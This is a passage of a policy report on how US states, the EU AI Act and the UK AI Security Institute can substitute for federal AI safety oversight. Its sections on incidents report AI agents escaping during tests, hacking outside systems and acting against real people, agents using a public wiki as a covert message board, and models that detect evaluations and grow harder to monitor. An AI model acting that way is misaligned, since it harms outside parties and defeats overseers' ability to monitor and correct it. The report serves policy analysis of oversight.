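The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three state laws. As CSIS notes, the EU can also designate smaller models. A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will.

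Article 55 of the Act then sets the main duties. The developer must test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the model and its hardware from attackers.

That wording is brief, so independent experts wrote a longer code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that follows the code has an accepted way to show that it obeys the law. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to prove its compliance another way.

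Under the safety chapter, a developer examines at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. The state laws have no equivalent requirement for manipulation. The developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept and tests the model against that limit. Around the time of release, it sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It must also name the attackers its security is meant to withstand, including insiders and hackers who don't work for a government.

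The Act does not require outside testing, according to CSIS, but signatories to the code agree to bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three civil society groups object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

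#### Incident reports

The code turns "without undue delay" into deadlines, which run from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

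The second row fills the largest gap in the state laws, because it covers a theft of weights even if nobody has been hurt.

The escapes of summer 2026 followed the same pattern. California decided that OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face fell below its reporting threshold. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to EU officials, both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew.

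Developers may still report late. In September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the European Commission said it had received an incident report. A Commission spokesman would not say when the report had arrived, and OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the episode for weeks (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

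For models on sale in Europe, EU law is almost a full substitute for a federal duty to assess risks and report incidents. The main gap is that the reports go to Brussels, so American officials will see them only if someone passes them on.

#### Staff who report breaches

A 2019 EU directive protects employees, former employees and contractors who report breaches of EU law, and it now covers the AI Act. The AI Office has also launched a confidential Whistleblower Tool for people who work with model providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

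An engineer in San Francisco can use the tool but would have little protection afterwards. California law governs the engineer's job, and SB 53 does not cover reports to foreign regulators. Signatories to the code are expected not to retaliate against staff who raise concerns with the authorities about systemic risk, so the AI Office could question a developer that fired the engineer. The engineer probably could not use the code to get the job back.

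### The Commission's enforcement powers

Developers have owed these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It can now escalate in stages:

1. It can demand documents and information. A false, incomplete or misleading answer can lead to a fine by itself.
2. It can test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must give them access.
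3. It normally holds a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.
4. It can order the developer to comply, reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
5. It can impose a fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For OpenAI, 3% of 2025 revenue would be about $390 million, or 390 times California's maximum penalty for a single violation. An implementing regulation took effect on August 10. It sets procedural rules for the technical means of access, how experts are selected, and a developer's rights to see the file and respond to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

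A withdrawal takes a model off the market, and a recall also covers copies customers already have. Both are practical for a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not for one with open weights.

#### What the 2026 amendments changed

EU lawmakers weakened other parts of the Act just before enforcement began. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a package called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2028. The package also banned, from December 2, 2026, AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

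The delay did not affect frontier models. The powers over general-purpose models are in separate articles, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* pointed out during the negotiations, and took effect on time.

#### What the Commission has used so far

The Commission has used only the first of these powers against OpenAI and Anthropic. Its AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". The office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions about Article 55 for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia.

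OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about their escaped agents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the office was asking developers about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. In November the Commission wanted more detail from the two companies, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

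The European Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to a Bloomberg story cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). That would be about five months after the Hugging Face attack, and a decision would take longer. The Commission could presumably move faster in an emergency, but it has never tried. In September its spokesman warned that it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases.

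The European Commission's power to demand access to models may have influenced companies before the Commission could use it. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament about its Mythos model, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that the Commission replied that it would secure access after August if it needed to. Anthropic then offered access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, which by September 10 was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A company that knows it will soon have to grant access has less reason to refuse, though there were also other pressures, including public alarm about Mythos.

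#### A small staff

In June, 40 of the 140 staff at the European Commission's AI Office worked on AI safety (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in late July (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Even if all 36 were technical specialists, there would be only about one for each company that received a request in August.

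The nonprofit Pour Demain, whose report Lawfare cites, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In the meantime, the AI Office can draw on a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, which held a special meeting on October 9 about loss-of-control incidents. Most of the experts work in academia, so they can advise on a difficult case but can't spend months testing a model. More money could fix the staff shortage.

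### The UK AI Security Institute

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the government's science and technology department, and developers give it early access voluntarily. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI tests models before and after release and works closely with defence science agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre is part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. AISI can therefore get expert help on secret threats from its own government, whereas the EU has no intelligence agency of its own that the AI Office could consult.

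#### What early access revealed

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. On December 2, 2026, AISI published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), which used AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models to track the properties that let such a monitor catch a misbehaving model. Many of those properties were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

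Good test results are becoming less reassuring because models increasingly suspect they are being tested, and may then behave better than they would in ordinary use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends.

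The 96% figure does not show that the model changed its behaviour. Interpreting it also requires knowing how often the model classifies ordinary work as a possible test. If it does so nearly all the time, its behaviour in tests may be a fair guide to its behaviour elsewhere. But every evaluator, including CAISI and the NSA, has a serious problem if the model can distinguish tests from ordinary work.

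UK AISI can do some of its work without early access. When it compared the cyber abilities of leading open-weight and closed models, it found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Anyone with enough computing power can test a downloaded model, and no government can cut off that access. So if American developers stopped cooperating, AISI could still study similar cyber abilities in open models some months later, but it would lose the chance to warn anyone before the first release.

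#### What it can do with a bad result

AISI can tell the developer what it found so the developer can strengthen the model's safeguards. AISI can also warn ministers and the National Cyber Security Centre, which can help banks and hospitals prepare. Or it can publish its findings. It published the monitoring results after Anthropic had already launched Mythos 5.2.

UK AISI cannot delay a release or fine anyone. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is "not seeking to mandate requirements" and wants to help industry develop shared practices that could later become formal standards. This restraint probably helps it keep developers' trust, but it also means that a developer can ignore a bad result. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI's position as delicate while calls for regulation grow.

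A government that relies on one foreign tester also risks interruptions when that tester has a safety failure, as AISI did. In August, AISI reported that AI agents had gone well beyond their task during a cyber evaluation and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests, restricted the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered how it designs them. It could not resume most testing until around October 1 (UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)).

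AISI is a partial substitute for federal testing. It has the skill and some of the secret knowledge needed, but it needs the developer's consent to see a model early and must rely on others to act on what it finds. The AI Office has the authority to act but far fewer testers, so the two would be more effective if they worked together. But developers might share less with AISI if they expected its findings to reach a regulator that could fine them.

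### Dependence on Washington

An American export order can interrupt foreign testing, as AISI found in June 2026. The interruption probably lasted less than three weeks, shorter than the pause after AISI's own accident, but AISI could do nothing to end it.

Stronger legal powers for Europe would not have solved this problem. If the AI Office had been able to demand access to Fable 5 that month, Anthropic would have faced an American ban on providing the model and a European fine for refusing. It would almost certainly have obeyed the US government, whose penalties include prison, and kept the model off the European market, leaving the AI Office with little to regulate.

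A future order might be easier to sustain. The law firm HSF Kramer noticed that Anthropic changed its privacy policy so that it can collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic could identify its foreign users, it could cut off their access without affecting Americans. The government would then face fewer complaints at home, and foreign testers might wait longer to regain access.

Allied leaders responded by talking about dependence. Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, said it was "never a good idea to have one option", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Earlier in June, before the order, the EU had launched a "tech sovereignty" plan to expand its own data centres and chip production, but these projects will take years. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese open models would be an attractive back-up for some uses, but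 that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centres or chips to make Washington reconsider.

Allies have also tried to pool their expertise. In May AISI agreed to share research findings with its Australian counterpart, and on June 30 Britain and Germany published a joint statement on managing the risks of advanced AI. The Australian agreement came before the June order, and the timing of the joint statement may be a coincidence. Shared findings would help if one country kept its access and the others lost theirs, but the June order covered all of them at once.

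### Functions a foreign regulator cannot reach

A foreign regulator has the least power over a model that its developer keeps for internal use. The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. Its preamble also excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

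Lawyers told reporters in October that the research exemption prevents the Commission from acting on the summer's escapes because they happened during tests. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans have suggested treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The lawyers have the better argument if a model had never been on sale. The exemption offers less protection if the model was already on the European market, and Stan reports that one of the two models in the Hugging Face attack was OpenAI's flagship, Sol.

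Even if the Commission wins that argument, it will mostly learn about internal risks after the fact, because the AI Office would normally receive the full report only around the time of release. California's quarterly summaries arrive sooner, so the state knows more about these risks than the Commission does.

Foreign regulators also lack access to some American secrets and cannot control some American military decisions. A European evaluator cannot test a model against the NSA's classified benchmark without American consent. The AI Act excludes systems used only for defence or national security, and even without that exclusion, no European regulator could restrict the Pentagon's use of a model.

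A European withdrawal order also could not stop a developer from using a dangerous model in an American data centre to help build the next one.

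## Whether Washington can cancel state and foreign safeguards

State and foreign AI safeguards give little protection as substitutes for federal ones if the federal government can remove them. An administration that drops its own safeguards may also want to get rid of California's AI laws. Congress could displace those laws with a statute, federal lawyers could ask a court to strike them down, and federal agencies could withhold money until the state stopped enforcing them. The US government cannot repeal a European law, but it can retaliate against the EU for enforcing one.

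### The executive order of December 2025

Republicans in Congress made the first attempt in May 2025, when the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing almost any state law aimed specifically at AI. The ban's supporters later cut the period to five years and tied it to broadband money, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Bullock, 2025, *AI Federalism*). An attempt to put a similar clause in that year's defence bill also failed.

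On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He told the Attorney General to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws. He also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national AI model disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

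An executive order can't displace state law by itself, because it is an instruction to federal officials. Preemption normally needs a statute, or a power that Congress has given to an agency. *Garamendi* made an exception for foreign policy, but this order mostly concerns domestic companies and US states. Trump implicitly accepted the limit by telling his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress. He also told them not to propose preempting state laws on state purchasing, child safety and data centres, though those exceptions don't bind Congress or the task force.

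The FCC's part of the plan looks weak. In 2017 the commission voted to repeal its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from favouring some websites over others, and to bar states from writing their own. A federal appeals court threw out the blanket ban on state rules in 2019, because an agency that gives up its authority over a subject usually can't stop states from regulating it. Congress has never told the FCC to regulate AI models. The commission's deadline also doesn't start running until the Commerce Department publishes its list, which was due on March 11, 2026. Jenner & Block's May newsletter *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) said the list had not yet appeared.

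### Lawsuits against state laws

The task force has few public results. The only known federal challenge to a state AI law began on April 24, 2026, when the Justice Department (2026) moved to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. The state's law, SB 24-205, was meant to stop AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as lending and hiring. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups but allowed discrimination meant to increase diversity. Officials from the department's civil and civil rights divisions announced the case without mentioning the task force. The department did not immediately answer when Axios asked whether the suit was part of the task force's work (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

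Within weeks, Colorado joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend its deadlines, and a magistrate judge barred penalties until the court ruled on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Legislators then replaced the law with SB 189, which mainly requires companies to notify people and offer human review. In *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, McDermott expected xAI and the Justice Department to challenge the new law too.

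Businesses had complained about SB 24-205 for two years and legislators had already postponed it, so the lawsuit was only one source of pressure. Still, the federal government did not have to win a ruling for a law it disliked to end.

The equal protection argument would not work against the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, because they don't concern the treatment of different groups. The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over any of them, though some members of Congress want it to. According to S&P Global, Representatives Evans and Langworthy wrote a letter asking for New York's RAISE Act to be added to the administration's targets because it made the state a "de facto national regulator".

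#### A claim about interstate commerce

Trump's order lists interstate commerce first among the possible grounds for a lawsuit. If the task force challenged California's SB 53 on that ground, a judge would first ask whether the law favours local businesses over out-of-state ones. It doesn't, and several of the companies it burdens most are Californian.

The government could then argue that California is controlling what companies do elsewhere, but this claim would probably fail. After *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, that argument is not enough by itself, and the government would have to show that the burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds the local benefits. SB 53's main burden is paperwork, much of which the large developers already produced voluntarily. Judges would also hesitate to rule that the burden of writing a report outweighs a chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

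A state rule about training would be easier to challenge. Frazier (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, told a House subcommittee that *Ross* does not protect such a rule, because the California pork law in that case left the product itself unchanged. "A pig is a pig", he argued, but models trained to meet different states' demands differ from one another, and no company can afford 50 training runs. Governor Newsom's proposal to let California cap recursive self-improvement would raise this problem directly, since a cap would govern how a developer builds its next model for everyone. The justices' votes in *Ross* were fractured, so lower courts could easily disagree about how the decision applies to such a cap.

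Free speech challenges may threaten disclosure laws more than challenges based on interstate commerce. The order told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation, because the requirement forced them to take positions on controversial subjects. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen is much closer to an ordinary fact about a product. But SB 53 also requires developers to explain how they judge catastrophic risk, and a company could argue that this is an opinion.

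### Conditions on federal money

The order also tries to put pressure on states through the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund for extending fast internet service. States with laws on the Commerce Department's list would lose their "non-deployment" funds, the money left after they pay for new networks. Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) put the delayed funds at about $20 billion.

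According to Lawfare, the broadband statute lets federal officials consider whether a state's plan for the money is in the public interest, and the administration apparently reads this as permission to consider the state's AI laws. That is a stretch for a statute about internet access. The Supreme Court requires Congress to state funding conditions clearly and to connect them to the purpose of the money. In 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island used these limits to stop the Transportation Department from making road money depend on help with immigration enforcement.

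So far the main effect has been delay. The head of the federal agency that runs BEAD promised guidance by the end of the summer, but *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported on September 30 that states were still waiting to learn how they could use all the money. In November, California accepted its funding but disputed the White House's conditions. *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reported that the state wanted to keep enforcing its net neutrality and telephone service rules, so the dispute was not about AI.

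California's entire BEAD allocation is about $1.9 billion, less than 1% of what the state spends in a year, so it could afford to lose the money. A small rural state considering its first AI law would find that harder. The order also directs every agency to consider whether it can attach similar conditions to its discretionary grants. Under those conditions, a state with an AI law could keep it on the books but would have to promise not to enforce it while the grant lasted. If courts allowed these conditions, states could risk losing much more than their BEAD money.

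### What Congress might give in exchange

Congress could remove all three state frontier laws with one statute, and courts could not block it on the ground that the president lacked authority. The 2025 ban would have removed state laws without replacing them, but the main 2026 proposals offer federal safeguards in exchange.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. For three years it would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. In return, the largest developers would have to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and would face fines of up to $1 million a day. Independent organisations would audit them under rules written by CAISI, which would become permanent in law and be authorised to receive $100 million a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes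 three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office said the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws would be "federalized" and state attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the federal standards.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thinks the draft is the best federal framework anyone has proposed, but that Congress should not pass it as written. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) argues that federal officials could write detailed audit rules and license auditors, while Illinois will have to rely on a few vague phrases in its statute. But the draft defines development broadly enough to cover training, fine-tuning and the decision to release a model. Courts usually consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban effectively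 regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law barred the state from doing. By that reasoning, a state law requiring chatbots to be safe for children might be preempted as a regulation of development if a company could comply only by retraining its model.

Bullock worries most about laws that states have not yet written. The existing laws were meant as a first step, and the draft would stop states from strengthening them through 2029 while models became more capable. Brad Carson, who runs the advocacy group ARI, similarly complained that the bill turns today's floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". These are good reasons to narrow the clause, but weaker reasons to reject simply replacing the three state laws with the federal version, a trade Bullock himself calls a reasonable compromise.

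On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill built from the draft's safety provisions. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer, a Commerce Department under secretary to oversee them, and licensed auditors for the largest companies. State attorneys general could choose to receive the incident reports. If states lost their own reporting laws, they could still learn about a danger this way, even when federal officials did nothing.

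*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a September Reuters report on talks between Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar about a bill that would override state AI laws. In exchange, the bill would legally require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes, and would let the federal government block the release of certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. No state can currently block a release on safety grounds, so the bill would create a new power rather than transfer one from the states. The senators had not published a text or settled who would test the models. If the officials given this power didn't want to use it, states would lose their laws and get very little in return.

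House plans from November would keep state laws that are stronger than the federal one. Congress often legislates this way. The federal minimum wage, for instance, is $7.25 an hour, and states can set a higher one. For AI, this would be the safest arrangement if a later administration stopped enforcing federal law, but it would give developers less of what they want from Congress, which is a single set of rules.

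#### After the midterm elections

Democrats won the November elections by a wide margin and will control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) counted as many as 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and 261 in the House, and judged strong AI legislation much more likely (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*).

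Democrats still can't write the law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to reach a final vote, and Trump keeps his veto, as Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes. On Hashim's figures, Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican House members. Trump can therefore demand preemption in exchange for his signature, and Democrats can refuse any bill that cancels state laws and offers nothing in return. A repeat of the 2025 ban looks very unlikely before the next Congress is elected in 2028, but a trade of federal safeguards for some preemption remains possible.

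The FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Thune will also lose control of the Senate's agenda then, and Cruz will lose control of its Commerce Committee. Trahan argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that her party can't wait until 2028 to act. In September, 26 state attorneys general from both parties also urged Congress to establish a comprehensive federal framework immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026).

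### Who should regulate while Congress is silent

Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, thinks states should leave frontier development alone even if Congress never acts. He cites the founders' reasons for replacing the Articles of Confederation, the weak national constitution of the 1780s. Under the Articles, New York charged fees to ships passing through its waters, and states' conflicting rules damaged trade. Alexander Hamilton and James Madison criticized this disorder in *The Federalist Papers*, and the new Constitution moved such matters to the national government. Frazier also argues that if California's rules shape the only version of a model, people in Ohio are governed without their consent by legislators they can't vote out. He would still let states regulate local uses of AI and set standards for what state governments buy.

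The consent argument has force against rules on training, but the history supports it less than Frazier suggests. The founders answered the disorder of the 1780s by giving Congress power to regulate commerce, and they separately listed what states could not do, such as coin money or make treaties. That list does not include protecting residents from dangerous products. New York's fees also took money from its neighbours, whereas a safety framework published in California is free for anyone in Ohio to read. Frazier cites the risk of AI-assisted bioweapons as a reason for national control, but that risk exists whether or not Congress acts.

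Bullock agrees that the federal government would ideally take the lead on frontier development, but he differs on timing and scope. His evidence is how Americans divided authority over earlier technologies. They had decades of experience with air travel before Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and displaced state laws on fares, routes and services. States kept their rules on matters such as airport zoning and airlines' liability for damaged luggage. Electricity took even longer. Towns regulated it first, states began to take over in 1907, and Congress put interstate wholesale sales under federal regulation in 1935. Nobody in the 1880s could have divided authority this way, because power stations then served only customers within a few miles.

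Bullock concludes that Congress should first decide how it wants to regulate and then preempt only the state laws that overlap with its own rules. He suggests that preemption might last two years at a time, since even three may be too long for AI. Frazier's supporters could fairly reply that it took half a century to settle how to regulate electricity, and that frontier developers might face dozens of conflicting laws long before Congress finished.

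The electricity case also shows what could happen if courts accepted Frazier's view. In 1927 the Supreme Court stopped Rhode Island from regulating the price of power that a local company sold to a buyer in Massachusetts, because the sale was a national matter. Congress had not yet given any federal agency authority over such sales, so nobody regulated them for the next eight years.

### Trade pressure on Europe

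The US government can change EU rules only by persuading or threatening the EU. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations hurt American companies. That August he threatened such countries with extra tariffs and limits on American chip exports, which would hurt any government trying to build its own AI industry. In November Lutnick told European ministers that a deal on steel and aluminium tariffs depended on changes to their digital rules. In December the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed those rules, from entering the United States.

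Trade pressure worked on Canada, which dropped its tax on large technology companies in June 2025, the day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks. The EU is harder to pressure because its market is much larger. Its negotiators insisted that its digital laws were not part of the trade agreement they reached with Washington that summer.

American pressure was probably only one cause of the changes to the AI Act. The Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules in November 2025. By then, the heads of dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the French developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause, and the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The duties on frontier models, which American developers had the most reason to dislike, did not change.

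Washington may have more success quietly pressing the European Commission to delay enforcement of the AI Act than pressing the EU to amend it, because an amendment requires a public vote and delaying a fine doesn't. The Commission enforces the Act and also negotiates trade for the EU. In September 2025 it reportedly held back a fine against Google for several days after its trade commissioner objected, then imposed €2.95 billion. Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation. The Commission would face the same conflict between enforcement and trade if it investigated OpenAI or Anthropic.

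The Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against the emergency tariffs took away Trump's quickest way to impose tariffs. He can still use section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices, but officials must investigate and consult first. Smith suggests that the midterm results could bring closer ties with Europe. Congress could narrow the president's tariff powers, though he could veto the bill.

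## How to hedge when some functions have no substitute

A hedge is a safeguard set up in one jurisdiction to limit the loss if the government of another drops or abuses its own. California's incident reports, for example, are a hedge in case the federal government stops asking developers about accidents. Some safety functions have good hedges, but others have none. The table starts with the functions that other governments can cover best.

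| Function | What it needs | Best substitute | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and incident reports | Legal authority, reach | Nearly full: three state laws and the EU AI Act | Thefts and near misses involving purely internal models |
| Whistleblower protection | Legal authority | Nearly full: state employment laws | Classified evidence; reports to foreign regulators |
| Independent audits | Legal authority, technical capacity | Partial: Illinois, from 2028 | Whether a developer's framework is good enough |
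| Civilian purchasing terms | A large budget | Partial: states that buy jointly | Federal contracts; models never offered for sale |
| Biological and cyber testing | Model access, technical capacity, some secrets | Partial: the UK's AI Security Institute and private evaluators | Comparison with secret knowledge and tools |
| Classified nuclear testing | Weapons secrets, model access | Partial: Britain or France; none in US states | American secrets; access if Washington objects |
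| Warnings about spies | Secret intelligence | Partial: allied intelligence services | Threats that only American agencies know about |
| Emergency stop | Speed, reach, secret intelligence | Partial: a governor, a state court or a foreign market ban | Secret dangers; a nationwide shutdown within hours |
| Chip export controls | Borders, leverage over foreign companies | Partial: the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan; none in US states | Worldwide reach; most rented computing power |
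| Clearances for American secrets | A federal decision | None | Everything |
| Commandeering a model for defence | Emergency authority | None | Everything |
| Safety terms in Pentagon contracts | Control of the contract | None | Everything |

The functions at the bottom are not necessarily the best places to spend money or political effort, because the federal government may be very likely to keep performing some of them anyway. For instance, no president is likely to give up the power to commandeer supplies in a war, so outsiders need to do little to protect it.

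### A simple model of the gap

Let *n* be the chance that the national government performs a function when the country needs it. Let *s* be the share of the function that a substitute can cover, and *a* the chance that the substitute survives lawsuits, preemption and political pressure. The expected gap is then:

gap = (1 − n) × (1 − s × a)

The first bracket is the chance that the national government fails to act. The second is the share of the work that nobody else does in that case. The gap ranges from 0, where the function is fully covered, to 1, where nobody performs any of it.

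This example applies the model to disclosure and an emergency stop, using invented numbers. Both functions start with n = 0.5 and a = 0.7, but a substitute can cover 80% of disclosure and only 10% of an emergency stop.

| | Disclosure (s = 0.8) | Emergency stop (s = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gap at the start | 0.22 | 0.465 |
| Reduction from raising n to 0.6 | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Reduction from raising a to 0.8 | 0.040 | 0.005 |
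| Reduction from raising s by 0.1 | 0.035 | 0.035 |

Making the federal government more reliable therefore helps the emergency stop about twice as much as it helps disclosure. Defending state laws in court helps disclosure eight times as much as the emergency stop, because states have so little power over emergencies to defend.

This ranking assumes that a failure does equal harm in both functions and that raising n by 0.1 takes the same effort in each. Federal work on disclosure would rank higher if a failure of disclosure did more than about 2.1 times as much harm as a failure of the emergency stop, or if the effort that raised n by 0.1 for disclosure raised it by less than about 0.047 for the emergency stop. The second condition is quite possible, since Congress can copy draft disclosure laws from the states but has never agreed on a shutdown power.

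The formula also treats the functions as separate. But the value of an emergency stop depends partly on disclosure, because officials can't stop a model if nobody has told them it is dangerous.

The value of *a* should be the chance that a substitute survives given that the national government has failed, because an administration that drops its own safeguards is more likely to attack California's. If *a* were only 0.4, the gap in disclosure would rise from 0.22 to 0.34. A foreign substitute may be worth more than its share of the function suggests, because American courts and Congress can't cancel it.

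### Abandonment and abuse

The model counts only the harm from missing safeguards, so it treats every increase in federal activity as a gain. But a government can also misuse a safeguard. Judge Lin found that Hegseth used a purchasing power to punish Anthropic when he labelled the company a supply chain risk. This differs from the White House telling CAISI to pause its public reports, which abandoned part of a function.

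More federal power reduces the danger of abandonment but can increase the danger of abuse. Suppose a new shutdown law raises n from 0.5 to 0.6, which closes 0.093 of the gap, but adds a 10% chance of a wrongful shutdown, which does half as much harm as having no stop in an emergency. The expected harm from abuse is then 0.05, so the law is still worth having. If a wrongful shutdown did as much harm as a missing one, the law would do slightly more harm than good. These numbers are invented too, but anyone proposing a new federal power ought to estimate both effects.

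In *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, Loesel (2026) argues against giving federal officials a veto over model releases. One administration might begin by asking for safeguards against cyber weapons, he says, and a later one might ask a developer to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. His example is China, which made online platforms register their algorithms in 2022 and extended registration to chatbots in 2023. Regulators then began withholding approval until they were satisfied with a model's politics. Loesel would keep CAISI's voluntary tests instead.

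American courts and elections make the same drift less likely in the United States, though the treatment of Anthropic shows that it isn't far-fetched. Loesel's alternative is the weaker part of his argument, because CAISI's voluntary agreements were in place in June 2026 and did not stop the Commerce Department from taking two models off the market. Officials already have a power they can abuse, so the fair comparison is between a new statute and the export letter.

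A statute could reduce both dangers by limiting the new power and closing the old route. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes an agency that would review frontier models for 30 days before release. In an emergency, it would have 72 hours to check a specific claim, such as a reported jailbreak. It could then order a temporary remedy, which would lapse unless the agency obtained independent validation and published a written decision within 30 days.

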